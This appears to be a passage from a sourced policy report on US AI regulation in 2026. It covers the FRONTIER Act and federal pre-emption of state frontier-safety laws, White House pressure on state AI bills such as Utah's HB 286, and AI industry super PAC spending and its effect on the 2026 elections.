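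Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but "preempt" others, such as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The distinction was mostly political. Roll Call found that the draft made no such distinction, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three frontier laws.

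Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft within hours, and that unions also objected. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), called it a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI safeguards, had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

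Some critics liked much of the draft. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged it the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier safety rules. It moved in both of the directions LawAI had recommended.

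| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
| California's training-data law | Overridden | Apparently kept, since it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| End of the override | After three years | No end date in the pre-emption section |
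| Developers with the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, both over three years |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The new test would cover companies that spend heavily on AI but have modest sales. The revenue tests in California and New York exempt many of these companies. A company with almost no sales would still be exempt from the main duties. The strictest tier, which includes continuing outside assessment, starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

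The bill would also give the federal government a power that California and New York dropped from their own bills. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or in-house use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison. But such orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds.

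The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's override is aimed at state laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. The override may also be broader than the federal duties that would replace those laws. The bill requires only frontier developers to report incidents, but it overrides state reporting rules for incidents involving any "AI model". As written, the bill might stop a state from requiring a smaller developer to report a stolen model, even though the bill wouldn't require that report either.

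The change from June to July is one of the clearer examples of advocates altering an AI bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its override of state laws reached too far. Seven weeks later the sponsors had narrowed the override to catastrophic risks, and Public Knowledge called the bill the best proposal so far. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, Trahan's office credits the group's criticism for the change. The sequence of events supports that account, since the objection was specific, the matching change came soon afterward, and the group reversed its position. However, a sponsor has reason to flatter a new supporter, and other critics wanted the same change, so Public Knowledge probably was not the only cause.

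The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill had the same six sponsors as the June draft. Its lack of progress so far is consistent with a warning that Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, gave after the June draft in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that pre-emption would require a bipartisan compromise but that even this might not be enough.

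### Is one national standard a good idea?

The best argument for a national standard is that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and it can act against a dangerous model in all states at once. If the country needs an official who can halt a model, that official should probably be federal.

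The sponsors also emphasize the burden of a patchwork of state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says the bill would give developers one standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Only three states have broad frontier safety laws, which resemble one another and place their main duties on large companies. Where deadlines differ, a developer can usually satisfy every state by meeting the shortest. A startup selling hiring software could face far more varied rules, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place, a concession that made the bill more acceptable.

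A patchwork of state laws could still become a serious problem. If ten states each required their own auditors, forms and definitions of an incident, a developer's safety staff might spend their time on duplicate paperwork. Congress could prevent this by overriding state rules, but it could also do so by making states accept a federal audit.

Most of the ideas that Congress is now considering came from the states. CSIS describes states as laboratories whose more modest laws could be a model for a federal one. When the Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, no state had enacted a frontier safety law. California, New York and Illinois all did so within about a year, and the safety plans, incident reports and audits in the FRONTIER Act come from their laws. If the moratorium had passed, it would have discouraged states from enacting these laws.

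A national ceiling also makes mistakes harder to correct. AI changes quickly and Congress seldom legislates on technology, so a weak federal rule could last for years while states were forbidden to improve on it. The June draft's three-year limit addressed this problem, but the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption section has no such limit.

Trahan's office answered a related worry in June by arguing that state attorneys general would prevent the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure". They would do so only partly, because they could enforce federal rules but not write stronger ones. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. An administration that disliked regulation could use this power to exempt developers, and the states would still be barred from regulating them.

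The case for a national standard depends on what Congress provides in return for overriding state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act offers a much better trade, especially because it includes the power to halt a model. It would be better still if its override expired or let states set stricter rules.

### Where things stand in December 2026

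The latest proposals, Trahan's revisions of November 2026 and the outline for another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make the federal standard a floor, leaving stronger state laws in force. If federal law required an incident report within 15 days and New York required one within 72 hours, New York's deadline would still apply there, whereas a federal ceiling would let developers ignore it.

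A federal floor, or minimum standard, would remove the main objection from governors and safety groups. But the industry would lose most of what it wanted from a federal law, because developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones. Some developers might still accept a floor if they expected a good federal law to make states less interested in writing their own.

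Supporters of pre-emption could again try to add it to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers settle the differences between the two versions late in the year, often in private, and Scalise tried to add pre-emption at this stage in 2025. The need for 60 votes in the Senate remains an obstacle.

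If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which makes a moratorium with no federal safeguards very unlikely. Trump could still veto a federal floor because it would preserve the differences between state laws that he has asked Congress to end.

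## How did White House pressure affect bills in Utah, Florida and Virginia?

President Trump moved against state AI laws before Congress had pre-empted them. His executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), threatened states that had such laws with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. Within three months, AI bills had stalled in Utah, Florida and Virginia. The administration's role is well documented in Utah but less clear in Florida and Virginia, where legislators may have had other reasons to drop the bills.

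### What the executive order has produced

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to bar states with those laws from some leftover broadband money. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants, such as a promise not to enforce an AI law while the grant lasted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when that law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

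The order's child-safety exemption applies only to the pre-emption law that officials were to draft for Congress. That draft could not propose overriding state child-safety laws, but the exemption does not restrict the task force, the Commerce Department's list or the funding conditions.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a Justice Department memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department joined xAI's Colorado lawsuit on April 24, the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026). In its announcement, the department quoted the heads of its civil and civil rights divisions but did not mention the task force. It also did not answer reporters who asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge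 to Colorado AI law* (2026).

A case in Minnesota shows how little protection the child-safety exemption gives. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI tools that make nude or sexual images of real people, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a brief in August supporting xAI and citing Trump's order. The department argued that the ban was broader than federal law, since it could cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned that excessive state rules could harm national security. The state's attorney general replied that xAI's own image tool had produced sexual images of people without their consent. One outside estimate put the number at 3 million images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which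 appeared to show children.

The judge refused to block the law, first on July 31 and again on September 4. The judge's reasons included the public interest in the ban and the nearly three months xAI had waited before suing, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). No ruling in the Colorado or Minnesota case is known to have found a state AI law invalid, and neither case concerns frontier safety. In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate the department's own AI enforcement, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

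The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11. It was still unpublished six weeks later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and does not appear to have come out since. The delay also holds up the part of the order most relevant to frontier AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and its deadline for doing so is 90 days after the list is published.

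The broadband threat depends on the same list. About $21 billion remained in the program, and states hoped to spend some of it on uses other than building networks, such as digital literacy. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that NTIA, the agency in charge, postponed its guidance in March, saying it needed to review comments. In September it offered part of the money for new connections and left other uses for later, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the rules on September 30. The delay may not have weakened the threat, because a state can hardly challenge a funding condition in court before it exists, and a cautious legislature may avoid any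 law that could end up on the list.

The FTC proposed a policy statement and took comments until July 31. In it, the FTC argues that federal law can override state laws that make companies distort their models' answers, and gives Colorado's law as an example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed that law. The argument would also be hard to use against a frontier safety law, because a developer can publish a safety plan without changing its model's answers.

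### Utah's HB 286

The White House contacted Republican legislators and asked them to drop their bills, a quicker method than lawsuits or funding rules. The best-documented target was HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google executive. Fiefia said the bill was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

Utah's bill resembled California's SB 53, with an added focus on children. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* reports that it would have required large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish plans for dealing with both, and report safety incidents to the state's AI office. The bill also protected whistleblowers, and PYMNTS reports that it capped penalties at $1 million. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense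 AI legislation* (2026) emphasized that the bill created no new regulator and gave individuals no right to sue.

On February 12, the White House sent the Utah senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", without giving a reason.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to HB 286 |
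|---|---|
| January 19 | Fiefia introduces the bill |
| January 27 | A House committee approves it, 8 to 0 |
| Around the start of February | White House officials begin urging Fiefia privately to drop it |
| February 5 | The House sets the bill aside without a vote |
| February 12 | The White House sends its memo |
| March 3 | More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states protest to Trump |
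| March 6 | The House strikes the bill's enacting clause, which kills it |

### Did the White House kill the bill?

The White House memo did not cause Utah's H.B. 286 to stall, because the House had set the bill aside a week earlier, on February 5. Two legislative trackers, PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, list that date. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* instead puts the memo a few days before the House acted.

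The private pressure may have begun early enough to prompt the majority leader, Casey Snider, to ask the House to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means holding it on the calendar to take up later. Axios' *Scoop*, the first report on the memo, quotes an unnamed source who said that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks. If so, the first conversations took place around the end of January, after the committee vote and probably before February 5. But legislators circle bills for many reasons, such as to negotiate an amendment or count votes. Snider may have been responding to the White House, or he may have requested a routine pause that the White House then helped make permanent.

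Utah leaders' later statements fit either explanation. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters, "I can understand some of the concerns the Trump administration had", and objected to a state telling the federal government what to do about national security, according to PYMNTS. The bill's main duties did not direct the federal government to do anything. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, also said that the White House had raised national security, but did not elaborate when asked. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, an advocate for the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

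Fiefia was more diplomatic and described the memo as the start of a dialogue. But according to Axios's source, the officials proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable. This suggests they objected to more than the duties about catastrophic risk, since they could have asked Fiefia to delete those and keep the child-protection plans.

Another Utah bill from the same session, on chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, provides a rough comparison. Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward with it, according to News From The States, so the same leaders were willing to regulate AI in a way the White House had not publicly attacked. But Republican leaders also opposed regulating how companies develop AI, which they feared would drive developers abroad. Fiefia denied that HB 286 regulated development. If the leaders sincerely disagreed, they might have stopped the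 bill even without White House pressure.

White House pressure probably killed HB 286. The bill had unanimous support in committee, the governor was publicly defending states' right to regulate AI, and legislative leaders cited the administration's concerns in explaining why it stalled. It is less certain that the bill would otherwise have become law, because only eight House members had voted on it and it still needed to pass both chambers.

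The Republican legislators' letter came too late to help. They wrote that they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, and pointed to the exemption for child safety in Trump's order. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a compromise with Republican states. The memo did not breach the wording of the order, because the exemption covers so little. But a legislator who had read that the president wanted to protect children could reasonably have expected the White House to welcome a bill about child-safety plans.

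### Florida and Virginia

Florida's bill had a much more powerful supporter in Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, who made an "AI Bill of Rights" one of his priorities. The bill had more than a dozen provisions on consumer protection, child safety and developers' responsibilities. The state senate passed it in early March, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, then refused to bring it up for a vote and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

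Perez's statement is direct evidence that the administration's position mattered, but he had other reasons to block the bill. He and DeSantis had been feuding since early 2025 over immigration and other issues, and he had refused the governor's priorities before. The president's position gave Perez a reason that Republican voters would respect, whether or not it was his main one. The Florida senate, which also had a Republican majority, knew what the White House wanted and passed the bill anyway. The speaker's own choice therefore seems to have decided the outcome. No memo like the one sent to Utah has come to light.

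Virginia's Democratic-controlled legislature tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in early 2026, partly for fear of losing federal broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. The session ended in mid-March, just as the Commerce Department's list was due, so legislators had to decide on most bills without knowing which laws might cost the state its grants.

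A dozen dead AI bills would not be unusual even without a funding threat. Virginia also lets committees carry bills over from an even-numbered year to the next session. Estimating the threat's effect would require knowing which bills had the votes to pass and which ones opponents attacked over the broadband money. Virginia is still the best sign that the threat influenced Democrats, and that it did so before any agency had written the rules to carry it out.

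### Has any Republican-led state defied the White House?

By early December 2026, only three states had enacted frontier safety laws, and all three had Democratic governors and legislatures. Illinois enacted its law seven months after Trump's order, which suggests that the order does little to deter states whose leaders gain nothing by pleasing the president.

Republicans have defied the White House on narrower subjects. Minnesota's ban on sexual images passed 197 to 1, so nearly every Republican in the legislature must have voted for it, although there is no sign that the administration lobbied them beforehand. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws and targeted bills were replacing broader ones. Levy attributes the shift mainly to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as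 too burdensome, a trend that began before the order.

Thad Claggett, an Ohio Republican who signed the letter to Trump, told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views on his bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, but only once the bill was ready. Waiting gives officials less time to stop a bill, but legislators still consider the president's reaction before they vote.

### Was the AI industry behind the pressure?

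The administration and parts of the industry wanted similar things. Andreessen Horowitz and other companies had been arguing that state rules create a patchwork and that states were regulating interstate commerce, and Trump made the same arguments in his order. The order requires the task force to consult the president's special adviser for AI and crypto. When Trump signed it, that adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had repeatedly criticized state AI laws. In Colorado and Minnesota, the Justice Department supported a company that had already sued.

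There is much less evidence about Utah. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* blames Sacks for the campaign against HB 286, and some of the bill's supporters put up billboards attacking him. ParentsRISE, an online safety group, suggested in a letter that a powerful industry was behind the opposition. But the memo came from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, and no public document shows that a company asked for it. Sacks and his colleagues may not have needed a request, since they already believed state rules would slow American developers.

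Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real motive, because Sacks had also pushed to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China. Sacks's position on chip sales is a fair reason to question his consistency, but it does not show that he was acting for AI developers. Emails between companies and the White House from January or early February 2026 would be much better evidence of that, especially if they mentioned HB 286 before officials first contacted Fiefia.

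## Did AI super PACs change who was elected?

Investors and executives in the AI industry have also tried to influence AI laws by spending on elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act narrowly lost to another supporter of the act. Elsewhere, the largest network mostly backed candidates who would probably have won without it, and it lost the close November race on which it spent the most. The money may have decided the Manhattan primary, but there is little sign that it made Congress or any state legislature friendlier to the industry.

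### The crypto industry's model

The main AI super PAC copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (CNBC, 2026). When the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat that year, Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

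The model depends on fear. A fund of $100 million can pay for a $10 million attack on only ten of the 535 members of Congress. But if nobody knows who the ten will be, hundreds of members have a reason not to offend the industry. This works only if politicians believe the attacks are effective, whether or not they are. So a group that follows the model has a strong incentive to advertise its victories.

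In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value. CNBC presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. The timing fits, but the 2024 elections also produced a president who had campaigned as a supporter of crypto and a Congress led by his party, so the law might have passed without Fairshake. The AI donors were copying a method that had an impressive record, but nobody had properly measured its effect.

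### Who paid for the AI super PACs?

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, saying it had more than $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Other donors include Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. The group wants one federal framework that overrides stricter state rules. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that it shares a strategist with Fairshake and, like Fairshake, has separate super PACs to support Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission). The network also includes a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI.

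The network's own fundraising totals are much higher than those in its election filings. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), more than $140 million by April 2026. Its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million by about July. The difference is probably pledges and money for the nonprofit.

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. But in June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had criticized the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI had said publicly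 that no outside political group represented its views.

Other donors also lost enthusiasm. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July through September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, Conway's colleague Jay Carney said that Conway regretted giving to it. The network still had more than $20 million, so a lack of money does not explain its low spending in the autumn.

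In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the network was hiding whom it pays. According to the complaint, Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that both companies were formed on the same day, shortly before the super PACs began buying advertisements. Both are registered in Delaware and list mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October, the network had routed more than $30 million through such companies, according to an Intercept analysis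 summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The center argues that federal law requires a super PAC to name the subcontractors who do the actual work. This is still an allegation, and it concerns who made the advertisements, but the super PACs did report their donors. The center suggests that the subcontractors may have wanted to avoid publicity or angering politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party.

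Public First, the main rival network, launched a few months after Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress run its party arms. Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, leads Defending Our Values. Both groups are tied to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that wants stronger AI safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. But Carson told CNBC that overriding them would be acceptable as part of a comprehensive federal law. Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

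Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence any election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that most observers had expected the first gift to pay for campaign advertisements. It is therefore inaccurate to say that Anthropic paid for the network's election spending. But if Public First Action would have paid for some public education anyway, Anthropic's gifts freed that money for elections. Between April and June, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC.

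Critics say that Anthropic promotes rules that would help its business. The company already publishes a safety policy, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a rival without one, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and some proposals would let the government halt its models. Leading the Future's donors have a commercial interest too, because they own shares in companies that would have to comply. The donations could come from self-interest or sincere belief, and most donors probably have some of both.

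Meta has its own groups, which focus on state politics. According to the aggregator Particle News, its commitments were $65 million for new partisan PACs and $45 million for another group, the American Technology Excellence Project. An anonymous spending tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups as of June 22, although it may have missed some spending in states with weak disclosure rules.

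The newest opponents of Leading the Future are much smaller. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organizers and funded by tech workers, supports strong AI safety rules and workers' rights. In July, a group of OpenAI employees said they would give it more than $200,000. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending that month.

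### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and then ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future made him its main target and had spent about $8 million against him by the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. Bores told supporters that night that "some of the most powerful people on the planet" had decided to make an example of him.

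More AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Reported totals differ because some cover only Public First and others include a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who favors AI regulation. Just after the primary, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share at roughly $13 million, while City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported about $18 million including Larsen's group. On June 26, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported $19 million for all the pro-safety groups.

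In November, Stan gave a higher figure of about $15 million for Public First alone, which is probably too high. In late October, Sledge counted $21.3 million from Leading the Future and Public First together. Subtracting the attacks leaves about $13 million for Public First.

Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. No AI group spent heavily to support Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC for him. Counting Bloomberg's money, outside groups spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, and a similar amount to help Bores. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler, for whom he had once worked, and from Governor Hochul.

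The attacks could still have decided the race if they moved at least two points of the vote from Bores to Lasher, or four points from Bores to the other candidates. That is plausible, because campaigning tends to work better in primaries. But the attacks also brought Bores attention and donors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who supported the RAISE Act, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

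Calvin is not a neutral observer, and a little-known candidate usually gains support during a campaign anyway, especially with $18 million behind him. There is no good way to tell whether Leading the Future's whole campaign lost Bores votes or won him some, and the polls don't settle it. After the two AI networks had spent a combined $2.55 million or so, each gave reporters a poll, and the two polls differed on whether Bores was ahead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A later Emerson College poll, published on May 21, had Bores and Lasher almost level.

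The primary changed very little about AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports pausing data center construction. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of them. Public First did lose a candidate who had drafted an AI safety law and would have brought unusual expertise to Congress. But if Leading the Future wanted the district to elect someone who would oppose safety rules, it failed.

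Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He thought Leading the Future's message was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. But Bores nearly won, which weakens that signal. Another legislator could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI bill brings $8 million of attacks but more than twice that in support.

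### Scott Wiener's race

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco the same year. He came first in the June primary with 41% of the vote. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi endorsed, came second with 30%. Saikat Chakrabarti spent at least $8.8 million and finished third with 18%, Mission Local reports. California sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, so Wiener and Chan, both Democrats, faced each other in November. Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Wiener.

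Leading the Future seems not to have opposed Wiener before his primary, since the $8 million it had spent against Democrats by about July equals what it had spent against Bores. Wiener was the obvious target if the group wanted to make an example of the legislator who had done most to regulate frontier AI, but he was also much better known than Bores and would have been harder to beat. His primary therefore doesn't test whether the group's attacks work, but it does show that writing two AI safety bills did not stop him from coming first.

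### What the win rates mean

Apart from the Bores race, both networks appeared to do extremely well in the primaries. By the end of June, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries, according to CNBC, and Public First's had won 10 of 11. Leading the Future's only losing candidate was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Such high win rates for two networks with opposing aims suggest that the results depended more on which candidates the networks chose than on the effect of their spending.

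In March, in the first primaries of the year, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans running for the House in Texas. Both had President Trump's endorsement and won more than half the vote, which let them avoid a runoff. Transformer noted that neither race was ever close. Public First took more risks. All three of its Texas candidates went to runoffs, and in North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee only narrowly won her primary after Public First's Democratic arm spent $1.62 million on her. If money changed any result in March, it was more likely Foushee's than Gober's.

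Fairshake's high win rate in 2026 came largely from backing favorites. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. Molly White, who tracks crypto and AI money, did a separate count and grouped the races by how close independent raters expected them to be. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Her total of 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, is close to Fairshake's own figure.

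If Fairshake's money had no effect, its 74 favorites would still probably have won. If each of the 18 competitive races were a coin toss, it would have won about 9 of them, for a total of 83 wins in 92 races, or 90%. That is one fewer than its actual total, so a group with no influence could have advertised almost the same win rate. The money may still have helped, since Fairshake may have supported weaker candidates in the close races, and most of its largest general election investments were in Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

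The record looks much worse when measured in dollars. Around half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent supported losers, mainly because the crypto industry put $64 million into the Ohio Senate race against Sherrod Brown, who still won back a seat. Neither count measures how many votes the money changed. A group that spent everything on one hopeless candidate and moved the result by five points would have a win rate of zero despite its large effect.

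### The November results

The AI groups largely stayed out of close races in November. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and about $10 million by the end, mostly in safe seats. The observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, which probably explains part of their caution. But Fairshake's method had also included spending small sums on likely winners, so avoiding close races was not a complete change of plan.

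Several accounts of the election combine AI money with crypto money, which is misleading because the crypto industry spent far more. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported the day after the vote that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races. About 86% of that was the $64 million spent in Ohio, all of it crypto money. The table covers some of the November races and shows only the AI money, including what the groups had spent there in primaries.

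| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's network | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
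| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary, from Larsen's group | Rutinel won |
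| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

The largest AI investment in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Reported totals vary by date and by which groups they include. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported $4.5 million on October 30, based on third-quarter filings. White reported nearly $4.1 million on November 4, and Stan reported $4.8 million the next day.

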